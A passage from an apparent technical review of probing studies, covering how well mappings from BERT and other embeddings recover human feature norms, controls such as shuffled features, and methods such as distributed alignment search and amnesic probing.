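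A lost hypernym also frees a place in the top ten, and the feature that moves up may be correct. About 29% of the original top-ten features were correct. If the replacements were correct at the same rate, a net loss of 0.23 would mean that the original mapping had listed about 0.33 correct hypernyms per concept. That rate could be higher for animals, which share many features. If the random draw left some hypernyms much more common than others, the mapping could still have gotten some right by predicting the common ones for every concept.

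Sample predictions from an earlier study give a rough idea of what share of a word's predicted features are hypernyms. *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) learns a vector for each feature in the same space as GloVe's word embeddings, so that a word's likeliest features are those nearest to it. For "kingfisher", the top ten included wings, a beak, feathers, a tail, legs, flying, eating, swimming and laying eggs. The only hypernym was "is a bird". Across the four sample words (the others are "avocado", "door" and "dragon"), five of the 40 predictions are hypernyms, counting "is food". These are illustrations from different norms and a different method, so they can't supply the missing McRae figure.

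### Category information in the other features

The kingfisher's list also shows why random hypernyms do not remove the bird category from a table. Wings, a beak, feathers and eggs together are enough to identify a bird. The experiment left those features unchanged, so the mapping could still use the bird category to predict them. A mapping that relied heavily on category information would therefore still have done well.

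Replacing "bird" and "animal" also leaves most of the similarity between concepts in the table intact. Suppose that a raven and a robin each have 13 features, all with the value 1, and share eight of them, including "bird" and "animal". Their cosine is 8/13, or 0.62. If random hypernyms remove those two shared features and create no new overlap, the cosine falls to 6/13, or 0.46, still far above the zero for two concepts with no shared features. A small fall in F1@10 is therefore to be expected whether the mapping tracks individual properties, categories or general similarity.

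A stronger version of the experiment would corrupt every feature that tends to go with a category, but that would make it similar to the shuffled control, in which the score did fall, from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Scoring hypernyms by themselves

Testing the argument requires a separate score for hypernyms. For each new concept, one could rank only the hypernym columns and check whether the correct ones come first, then repeat the procedure with random hypernyms. If "bird" ranked near the top for ravens with the real table, and the assigned names ranked no better than chance with the random one, the mapping would be sensitive to hypernyms even though the pooled score had barely changed. If the two rankings were equally accurate, the result would directly support the conclusion that Herasimchyk and colleagues draw. They report only the pooled score, and give a single figure for it without the spread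 over repeated random draws.

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues also scored different types of property separately, though without this corruption. In *How well do distributional models capture different types of semantic knowledge?*, they predicted properties of concrete nouns from four sets of embeddings built from text. The embeddings did better on taxonomic properties, such as being a fruit, than on attributive ones, such as being red or round.

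Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, replicated that result with newer language and image models. They trained a separate linear classifier for each of 278 attributes derived from the McRae norms and tested it on new concepts, so success on "has legs" could not make up for failure on "is a bird". Their F1 measures how well a classifier finds the concepts that have a given attribute, whereas F1@10 measures how well a mapping lists the attributes of a given concept.

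Oneata and colleagues also addressed missing entries in the McRae norms, where people listed "has teeth" for the tiger but not for the cat. Scoring against these norms counts a correct prediction that a cat has teeth as an error. To fill these gaps, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to judge every attribute for 1,854 concepts. On ten attributes they checked, its answers agreed with 94% to 100% of the original positive entries. Derby and colleagues likewise noted that many of their own predictions were reasonable but absent from the norms.

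These studies make it likely that hypernyms are among the easier McRae features to predict, which fits badly with a mapping that ranked hardly any of them in its top ten. But the studies used different embeddings and methods, and a classifier trained on one feature doesn't have to rank it in the top ten against 2,525 others, as the mapping did. The classifiers' scores also don't show by themselves that they detect more than general resemblance. Showing that requires tests on properties shared by dissimilar things.

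### Why shuffled features score above zero

Herasimchyk and colleagues also rely on the shuffled control, in which the mapping scored 0.10 on McRae even though BERT's embeddings contain no information about which random features a concept received. They infer that randomness can be learned to some degree if the table is sparse enough.

As described in the paper, a concept with four features received four others drawn from all those in the norms. If every feature was equally likely to be drawn, a mapping could have reached the reported F1@10 of 0.10 only by luck. A new concept has on average 13.4 of the 2,526 features, so each guess has a 0.0053 probability of being right. Ten guesses yield 0.053 correct features on average, for an F1@10 of about 0.005. (This calculation also does not come from the paper.) The reported score is about 20 times higher and corresponds to roughly 1.2 correct features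 per concept. For Buchanan, the same reasoning gives 0.003, compared with a reported 0.06.

The scores make sense if the shuffle kept common features common. A predictor could then list the ten most frequent features for every concept without using the embedding. It would get 1.2 of them right on average if each feature applied to about 63 of the 541 concepts, which is plausible for these norms. After merging features with similar wording, Oneata and colleagues counted 121 concepts for "is dangerous" and 39 for "lays eggs".

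The published descriptions do not make clear what the shuffle preserved. In the follow-up, Abdelhalim and colleagues mention only sparsity and the range of values, although the original paper gave every random feature the value 1. Under any shuffle that assigns features to concepts at random, a concept's embedding is statistically independent of its features, so the best prediction for a new concept does not depend on its embedding. A score above chance can then come only from regularities in the columns, such as some features being more common than others, or from a flaw in the test.

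The control is therefore a useful estimate of how much a mapping can score without using the word. If the shuffle preserved frequencies, listing common features would also score about 0.10 on the real McRae norms, because the list is the same for every word. The remaining 0.15, or about 1.8 of the 2.9 correct features, would depend on the embedding. Herasimchyk and colleagues are right that treating the whole 0.25 as evidence of knowledge in the embeddings would overestimate that knowledge. The same results also show that the mapping is sensitive to which features belong to which concepts.

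### Stronger claims in the follow-up

The follow-up states the conclusions more strongly. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores" as the real ones. But their table has the same figures as the original paper: 0.10 for shuffled features against 0.25 for real ones, 0.06 against 0.18, and 0.30 against 0.74. The shuffled features reached between 33% and 41% of the real scores. They come closer to their own ceilings of 0.13, 0.11 and 0.59, but those ceilings apply to the shuffled tables and don't measure the gap between real and shuffled features.

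From the random-hypernym experiment, the paper concludes that the mapping is "insensitive to semantic identity". But the experiment corrupted only one kind of feature, so the 0.02 drop in pooled F1@10 can't support so general a claim, and the 0.15 drop after shuffling all features contradicts it. The hypernym result does show that pooled F1@10 detects errors in hypernyms poorly, so a good overall score is weak evidence about taxonomy in particular.

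Agreement between the two papers adds little weight, because Abdelhalim and colleagues reused the code and data of the earlier study.

### Ceilings that depend on the method

The self-mapping ceiling is central to the claim that the method determines the scores. When McRae is both source and target, the input contains every answer, yet PLSR scores only 0.27. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this to sparsity and argue that we cannot tell whether a score of 0.25 reflects missing information or the limits of the method. Scores on different norms therefore cannot be safely compared. BERT scores 0.18 on Buchanan and 0.25 on McRae, but this does not show that it represents the McRae features better.

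Sparsity accounts for only part of the low ceiling. The paper reports that 67% of McRae features belong to a single concept. When that concept is in the test set, the feature never occurs in training, so no method could learn to predict it. But these features make up only about 23% of the concept–feature pairs (1,690 of 7,259), which leaves about ten learnable features for the average concept. A method whose top ten predictions were all correct would score 0.85.

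The bottleneck is a more likely cause. To copy a table exactly, a linear map has to pass every column through unchanged, and a map limited to 25 numbers can't do that for 2,526 columns. A small k makes sense for BERT, where a larger one fits noise, but self-mapping has no noise to fit, so a larger k should help. The paper lists one value of k for each set of norms and does not mention choosing another for the ceiling. If k stayed at 25, then 0.27 measures how well 25 patterns can summarise the McRae norms, and a different k would have given a different ceiling.

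Even with BERT as the source, the margin below the ceiling changes with k. On Buchanan, PLSR scored 0.18 with k = 80 and 0.21 with k = 300, close to the stated ceiling of 0.22. (The researchers preferred 80 because it gave a lower squared error.)

Results on other embeddings suggest that 0.27 is not a firm limit for McRae. For each new concept, Derby and colleagues predicted as many features as people had listed. PLSR with k = 120 got 33.0% of them right from GloVe embeddings, and Feature2Vec got 35.3%. If the first ten predictions were at least as accurate as the later ones, F1@10 would be roughly 0.28 for PLSR and 0.30 for Feature2Vec. The comparison is loose because the studies divided the concepts differently.

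### Dense tables and misleading scores

The score of 0.01 for dense random values looks like a clean failure, and Herasimchyk and colleagues contrast it with the partial success on shuffled features. However, filling the McRae table with random numbers leaves hardly any zeros. If every positive value counts as a listed feature, as it does in the original table, each concept now has 2,526 features and any ten predictions are all correct. F1@10 is then

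2 × 10 / (10 + 2,526) = 0.008,

which rounds to 0.01. The worst predictor and the best one would both get that score. The researchers themselves note that F1 does not suit continuous norms, in which every feature has a positive value, and the random table has the same problem.

The character-length control supports this reading. When the character-length version of McRae is mapped to itself, it scores only 0.01 on F1@10 but 0.93 on neighbourhood accuracy, so the mapping closely reproduced the arrangement of the concepts despite the low F1 score. The F1 scores of 0.10 for shuffled features and 0.01 for dense random ones therefore cannot show that sparse random features are easier to predict than dense ones.

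On Binder, which is scored by ρ, the character-length result is a serious problem for property inference, because a meaningless table scored about as well as people's ratings. The researchers suggest that the control gives many features equal ranks. The rankings are also much the same for all short words. "Sun" and "dog" both have three letters, so they differ from "taste", "bright" and "temperature" by 2, 3 and 8 letters. "Tree" differs by 1, 2 and 7, which gives the same order. For any word shorter than all the feature names, the control ranks the features by their length. If ρ compares the rankings within each concept, a predictor that outputs the same ranking for every word will do very well.

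Part of the 0.74 for the real ratings could arise in the same way, because some Binder scales probably receive high ratings for most words. A baseline that always predicts each scale's average rating would show how much, but neither paper includes one. Without it, a high ρ on Binder is weak evidence that the mapping uses the information in a particular word's embedding.

### Neighbourhood accuracy and shared geometry

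Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the mapping does reproduce which concepts are similar. To measure this, they find a concept's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in the norms and count how many remain neighbours in the predicted table. The results below show the self-mapping ceiling in brackets.

| Target | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms | 0.37 (0.49) | 0.18 (0.28) | 0.56 (0.92) |
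| Dense random values | 0.19 (0.22) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.45) |
| Shuffled features | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.02 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.47) |
| Character-length differences | 0.25 (0.93) | 0.06 (0.86) | 0.30 (0.95) |

They point out that this measure gives much more sensible results than the others. Random tables score low whether sparse or dense, and character lengths no longer score close to the real ratings. From this they conclude that embeddings and norms do share information, in the form of geometric similarity rather than individual features.

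The random scores are what guessing would produce. If Abdelhalim and colleagues looked for neighbours within each test set, a McRae concept had about 53 candidates, and ten random picks would include 10/53, or 19%, of the true neighbours. Chance is also 19% for Binder, but 2% for Buchanan. They are therefore mistaken to call the neighbourhood accuracy of shuffled features "competitive". Buchanan seems to do so badly because its chance level is much lower. Its 0.18 is about eight times chance, whereas McRae's 0.37 is only twice chance.

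The character-length control, which treats words of similar length as neighbours, scores somewhat above chance on all three tables. BERT's embeddings therefore probably contain some information about word length. Word length is a property of words, though an uninteresting one, so detecting it would not be a failure of the measure.

The researchers' conclusion that the mapping recovers part of the similarity structure of the norms is well supported. Their claim that it recovers no individual features does not follow from neighbourhood accuracy, which cannot detect them. Testing that claim requires scoring the features themselves. If someone scrambled the column names after the mapping had made its predictions, so that "bird" became "fruit" and "has a beak" became "made of steel", every cosine would stay the same, and so would neighbourhood accuracy. F1@10 would collapse, because the named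 features would no longer match.

Herasimchyk and colleagues address the objection that, in a table of features, being similar simply means sharing features. With values of 0 and 1, the cosine between two concepts is the number of features they share divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of features they have. Predicting that a raven and a robin are neighbours therefore means predicting that they share features. The researchers accept that the two geometries have a common cause, but argue that equal cosines can come from entirely different features, so a match doesn't show which properties produced the similarities in the embeddings.

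That is correct, and it limits what anyone can infer from neighbourhood accuracy alone. The papers report this measure for the real norms and the other controls but not for random hypernyms, where it would have been informative. If the corrupted table kept most of its neighbourhoods, that would help explain why F1@10 barely fell.

### The earlier case for property inference

Herasimchyk and colleagues began by reproducing earlier work. Part of that work was by Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, whose 2023 paper *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* used property inference to study how a word's meaning shifts with its context. Chronis and colleagues trained their mappings on vectors from BERT's layer 8, either averaged over up to 200 occurrences of each word or divided into clusters of similar uses. They then applied the mappings to single occurrences.

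One test compared pairs of occurrences of the same noun. If two senses are far apart in WordNet, a database of word senses, their predicted feature vectors should be far apart too. With partial least squares regression (PLSR), the correlation between the two distances was about 0.4 for McRae and Buchanan features. But BERT's own vectors had a correlation of 0.41 without any mapping, so the result shows that the mapping preserved similarities between senses, not that the individual features were right. This fits the geometric account of what such mappings do.

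A test with homonyms examines the predicted features more directly. The McRae norms have separate entries for 20 ambiguous words, such as "hose" for watering and "hose" for wearing. Chronis and colleagues removed these words from training and predicted features for their occurrences in real sentences. They scored the ranking by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct features come first. The best methods reached 0.50 on the McRae homonyms, compared with 0.36 for the best published result on ordinary McRae concepts. The mapping may have succeeded because a hose in a garden resembles other garden equipment, but it still had to predict features that people had listed for that sense.

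They also compared the same word in nearly identical sentences. "Meals" scored 0.18 on the feature "measure" in "They consumed an ugly five meals" and 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals". Linguists had already argued that the unusual word order presents the noun as a single quantity. They also swapped the subjects and objects of 486 sentences, producing sentences such as "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". Predicted ratings for features such as "body" and "human" tended to fall when a word moved from subject to object. A predictor that relied only on how common each feature is would have given a word the same ratings in both versions, so frequency cannot explain these differences.

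The experiments of Herasimchyk and colleagues do not test these results, because at layer 0 both kinds of hose have the same vector. Their general warning still applies. Chronis and colleagues concede that with a trained mapping one can't be certain which effects come from the model and which from the probe. Their examples also show that a mapping produces features even when none are suitable. For figurative uses of "fire", the most distinctive McRae features included "has legs" and "is hard". The McRae norms cover only concrete nouns, and nothing in the output indicated that the mapping was being applied outside the range of its training data.

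## Telling category membership apart from similarity

Similarity comes in degrees, whereas an item usually either belongs to a category or doesn't. Members of a category can also be unlike each other, as penguins and hummingbirds are, and non-members can resemble members, as bats resemble birds.

A rule that uses only overall similarity accepts an item with vector x if

cos(x, c) > t,

where c is the category's centroid (the average of its known members) and t is a threshold. If an outsider lies closer to the centroid than a member does, no threshold classifies both correctly. Cases like this are what a test needs, because a similarity rule and a membership rule agree on everything else.

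### What a test for wheels has to include

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to recognise things with wheels, using cars, buses and bicycles as positive examples and apples, cheese and tigers as negative ones. The classifier can score perfectly on these examples just by separating vehicles from food and animals. To check whether it detects wheels, the researcher could test it on a vehicle without them, such as a sled.

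Sommerauer and Fokkens ran into this problem in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. They started from the CSLB norms, in which people listed properties of 638 concepts. Like the McRae norms, these omit some obvious properties. For example, the falcon is listed as a bird but not as an animal. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore inferred some negative examples by logic, since anything that is food almost certainly has no wheels. But as a result, nearly all the negative examples for "has wheels" were foods, animals and plants.

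The researchers looked for closer examples by collecting words near the centroid of the positive examples and near seed words such as "car", "sledge" and "ship". Crowd workers then judged whether each thing had the property, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. The final set for wheels had 79 positive examples and 349 negative ones, including many vehicles without wheels.

They compared two ways of predicting from word2vec embeddings whether a word has a property. The first used only similarity and accepted a word if it was among the n words nearest to the centroid. They tried values of n from 100 to 1,000 and reported the best result for each property. The second was a trained classifier, either logistic regression or a small neural network, tested on each word after training on all the others. If only the classifier succeeded, they took this as a sign that the embeddings captured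 the property separately from general similarity.

The table gives their F1 scores, using the first of two runs for the neural network. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows what a rule that accepted every word would have scored, given the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Neural network | Accepting every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
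| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Is found in seas | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Is used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Is dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Kills | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Is made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Is black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Is red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Is yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The classifiers did better than the nearest-neighbour method on every property, and Sommerauer and Fokkens cautiously concluded that embeddings capture properties that affect how things interact, such as being dangerous, better than they capture colours. However, on seven of the nine properties, the nearest-neighbour method did worse than simply labelling every word as having the property. A low enough threshold on cosine similarity can always match that baseline, so the limit of 1,000 neighbours must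 have hurt the method on properties shared by words scattered across the space. The large gaps for cooking and danger therefore exaggerate how much the classifiers gained from using more than similarity. Sommerauer and Fokkens proposed a fairer comparison, with a classifier whose only input is the cosine similarity to the centroid.

They had also expected "is black" and "is made of wood" to be unlearnable from text, yet the classifiers did well on both. They suspected that the choice of examples explained this, since many of the negatives for wood were animals and food, and many of the positives for black were animals. On smaller sets made up only of crowd-judged words, which lack this bias, the classifiers still outperformed the nearest neighbours. For "is dangerous", the neural network scored 0.86 and the nearest neighbours 0.61.

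The results for individual words are more persuasive than the averages. Unlike the nearest neighbours, the classifiers correctly labelled a sled and a skidoo as having no wheels, and a unicycle and an ambulance as having them. A rule that separated vehicles from food would have given all four the same label. The classifiers also labelled cocaine, methamphetamine and oxycodone as dangerous, although all three lie far from a centroid dominated by weapons. This example is weaker because whenever one drug was tested, the other two were in the training set. A classifier could have learned several clusters of dangerous things, including one of drugs, and labelled the third drug by its similarity to those clusters.

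Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on words that can name both, such as "chicken" and "rabbit". F1 was 0.88 for "is an animal" but only 0.36 for "is food", although labeling every word as food would have scored 0.79. The classifiers detected only the sense that dominated each word's vector.

Probes on language models face the same difficulty when a concept and another property tend to occur together. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures how strongly such probes respond to the other property. When the two were closely associated in the training data, this sensitivity reached 0.63 and 0.83 for two models on a set of restaurant reviews. Erasing the other property reduced it to 0.14 and 0.34 but changed how accurately the probes decoded the concept by less than 0.01, so accuracy alone would not have revealed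 the difference.

### Ordering items within one category

Another way to rule out the vehicles-and-food shortcut is to compare only members of the same category. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, did this with GloVe embeddings. To rank animals by size, they subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge", averaged the nine differences, and projected each animal onto the resulting line:

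size score = v_animal · (v_large − v_small).

The method has no training stage, so unlike a probe it cannot memorise labels. Human ratings enter only when the researchers evaluate the ranking.

They tested 52 combinations of nine categories and 17 features, each rated by 25 people. The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations exceeded 0.5. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost, where the method tended slightly to rank expensive cities below cheap ones. Disagreement among the raters does not explain most of the failures, since the ratings were highly reliable (median reliability 0.94).

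*Semantic projection*, the preprint of the study, describes shuffling the projected scores among the items 10,000 times to check whether the results were due to chance. After correction for the number of tests, 32 of the 52 results were significant on both this correlation and a measure of how often the method put pairs of items in the right order.

As a control, Grand and colleagues also projected the items onto only one end of the scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", and the median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.06. Plain distance to either end did even worse. The difference between an animal's closeness to "big" and its closeness to "small" is therefore a good predictor of its size, although closeness to "big" alone predicts little. Subtraction probably helps by cancelling what the two words share, including the contexts in which people discuss size at all.

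However, the results do not show that each line isolates its feature. A line for danger might rank animals partly by size, since directions for named features often overlap. Size and danger are also matters of degree, so the results do not show how well embeddings represent yes-or-no category membership when it conflicts with similarity.

### Invented properties in language models

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, created cases where category membership and similarity conflict. They gave a model a premise such as "birds are daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable, yes or no. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the model cannot recall the answer from its training text and has to rely on how the two nouns are related. The design comes from psychology, where Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people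 extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

The researchers took 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. For a category with k members, they added k non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar. This made 4,032 pairs for each of two similarity measures. One, the word-sense measure, uses vectors built from the contexts in which each sense of a word appears. The other, SPoSE, uses vectors fitted to human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out.

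SPoSE gives the following similarities to "bird".

| Bird | Similarity | Not a bird | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.95 | Bee | 0.92 |
| Pelican | 0.90 | Gazelle | 0.87 |
| Penguin | 0.82 | Cabinet | 0.08 |

A similarity threshold low enough to accept the penguin also accepts the bee and the gazelle. Raising it enough to reject the bee also excludes the pelican.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested four models that developers had trained to follow instructions. They compared the probabilities of the two answers,

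P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

and counted a response as correct if this value exceeded 0.5 for a member or fell below 0.5 for a non-member. They called the proportion correct taxonomic sensitivity. They also correlated the value with the similarity of the two nouns.

| Model | Sensitivity (word-sense pairs) | Correlation (word-sense) | Sensitivity (SPoSE pairs) | Correlation (SPoSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
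| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the questions made little difference. When the property in the question differed from the one in the premise, the models correctly preferred "No" at least 83% of the time, so their answers were not based only on the pair of nouns.

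The paper gives chance as 0.5, but that baseline is too low to distinguish membership from similarity. Half of the non-members are very unlike the category, so a rule that accepted everything at least moderately similar to it would classify those non-members and all the members correctly, for a score of about 0.75. Three of the SPoSE scores are only slightly higher than that.

The correlations are ambiguous too. In this design, members are more similar to their category than the average non-member is, so a model that answered purely by membership would also show a positive correlation with similarity. If the similar non-members were exactly as close as the members, that model's correlation would be about 0.43, based on a rough calculation that ignores differences between categories. All the word-sense correlations are lower.

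For each category, Rodriguez and colleagues divided the pairs at the median similarity. The models' average preference was usually "Yes" for members, even in the less similar half, and seldom "Yes" for non-members, even in the more similar half. Llama was an exception with SPoSE. A rule based on the similarity measure would have rejected the less similar members and accepted the more similar non-members. Still, greater similarity raised the probability of "Yes" for both members and non-members. So membership seems to determine most answers, while similarity shifts the model's confidence and sometimes changes the answer.

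This argument depends on two similarity measures, neither of which comes from the models being tested. If a model's own vectors place penguins closer to birds than bees are, similarity could still explain its answers. The researchers chose external measures because each model's own similarities would have selected different non-members, making the models hard to compare.

Reversing the nouns in a question can also help distinguish category membership from similarity. Every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. A model that uses category membership should answer "Yes" when asked whether robins are daxable given that birds are, and "No" when the nouns are reversed. The models switched from "Yes" to "No" in only 24% to 49% of cases. However, a "Yes" to the reversed question is not clearly wrong, since people also generalise from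 robins to birds.

### Swapping part of the vector

Because a model's answers don't show how it reaches them, Rodriguez and colleagues looked inside the models with distributed alignment search, a method that tests a hypothesis about an intermediate step in a computation. They hypothesized that the model first determines whether the second noun is a kind of the first, then uses the result to answer. If some part of the internal vector holds that result, copying that part from one prompt to another should change the answer accordingly.

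The search works as follows:

1. The researcher takes a base prompt about unrelated nouns, such as birds and orchids, and a source prompt about related ones, such as birds and robins.
2. The model processes both, and the researcher records its vectors h_base and h_source at the same layer and position.
3. A matrix W re-expresses each vector in new coordinates. This step is needed because the result may be spread over many of the original coordinates.
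4. The researcher replaces some of the base vector's new coordinates with those of the source, then converts the vector back.
5. The model continues from the altered vector. According to the hypothesis, it should now answer "Yes" about orchids.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write steps 3 and 4 in one formula:

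ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_source].

I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to exchange and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts W to make the answers match the hypothesis as often as possible, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of new prompt pairs for which the altered model gives the predicted answer.

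For example, in the five-word space, we can replace each word's two coordinates with their sum and difference. Hammer, at (1, 5), has the sum 6 and the difference −4, while robin, at (5, 2), has 7 and 3. If we give hammer robin's difference but keep its own sum, it has 6 and 3, which convert back to (4.5, 1.5). The imaginary model from the first section completes "it is made of" with "steel" only if the second coordinate exceeds 3.5, so it now completes the sentence about the hammer with "flesh".

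Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search on 3,000 prompts and tested it on the rest. Swaps at the first noun had little effect, but swaps at the last token of the second noun worked well around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. A flexible search might create a connection that the model lacks, so the researchers repeated it with "Yes" and "No" mapped to the unrelated words "chart" and "view", a check similar to the control tasks used for probes. Scores were always lower with the unrelated words.

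They then tested the swaps only on hard pairs, which are members with low similarity to their category and non-members with high similarity to it. These scores are the best for any location in each model.

| Model | All pairs (word-sense) | Hard pairs (word-sense) | All pairs (SPoSE) | Hard pairs (SPoSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
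| Llama 3, 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

In another version, the training pairs contained only similar members and dissimilar non-members, so either membership or similarity was enough to fit them. Scores again fell substantially on hard pairs. The researchers conclude that membership and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the part of the vector that controls the answer.

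The drops show that similarity influences the swap's effect, but a score of 0.63 also counts against similarity alone explaining it. If the exchanged coordinates carried only SPoSE similarity, a swap from a penguin prompt should tend to produce "No" and a swap from a bee prompt should tend to produce "Yes", which would give a score well below 0.5.

The drop could come from the models' own mistakes instead of entanglement in the vector. For each model, the score on all pairs is close to its taxonomic sensitivity. Suppose a model misclassifies a bee as a bird at an earlier layer. A part of the vector that held only the model's classification would then hold the wrong one, and transplanting it would produce the wrong answer. Testing the swaps only on hard pairs that the model answers correctly would separate the two explanations.

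Rodriguez and colleagues applied a filter of this kind by reversing the nouns. They took swaps that had changed "No" to "Yes" and repeated them with each pair of nouns in the opposite order. In the larger Gemma model, swaps at the second noun still produced "Yes" in only 7% or 8% of cases, depending on the similarity measure. Swapping a part of the vector that carried only a symmetrical similarity between the nouns should have worked equally well in both orders. In the smaller Gemma model, however, 71% to 77% of the swaps still produced "Yes". That model's answers became much more sensitive to the order of the nouns when the prompt was worded differently, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

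### Information that can be read but isn't used

Distributed alignment search tests whether information affects the model's answer, whereas a probe tests only whether a researcher can extract it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured how much the two differ by deleting properties from BERT's final-layer vectors and recording how well the model could still predict words. Deleting a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in the remaining directions. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

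They compared each deletion with deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
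| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe can detect where a phrase starts far more accurately than chance, yet deleting that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much deleting the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

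Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the tests above. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. This information may help a little when BERT has to guess from context.

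The result for dependencies has the opposite weakness. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only about 30. That would impair almost any ability, so the fall to 7.05% is weak evidence about grammar in particular.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average vector for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It removes only one direction per label, or 41 for dependencies. LEACE, a related method, has been proven to remove all linearly readable information about the property. The table compares mean projection with the paper's own rerun of the iterative method. The figures are percentages of words predicted correctly,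 which was 94.12 before any directions were removed.

| Property | Iterative: property removed | Iterative: random removal | Mean projection: property removed | Mean projection: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

With the iterative method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results aren't evidence that BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage every time. Most of the loss was in words such as determiners, pronouns and conjunctions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the vectors and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered to about 97%.

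The newer methods therefore support the original claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but they find a much smaller effect. For dependencies, the loss is about 15 points, compared with about 87 in the original study. These results concern grammatical properties, and a separate experiment would be needed to show what a model loses without semantic categories such as "bird" or "tool".

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap in other models between what a probe can detect in a model's vectors and what the model uses to answer. It divides the vectors into many component features and ranks them by their importance to a probe for true statements and, separately, by their importance to the model's own True or False answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features important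 only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but much less than those that ranked high on both lists.

An unchanged output after deletion can also mean that too little was deleted. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot establish whether a model needs a property. In two models of around 150 million parameters, with 768-dimensional vectors, removing up to 256 directions brought new probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. These partial deletions still reduced performance at judging whether a count is odd or even by 71% in one model and 89% in the other, while removing random directions reduced it by at most about 2%.

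### When the intervention creates the effect

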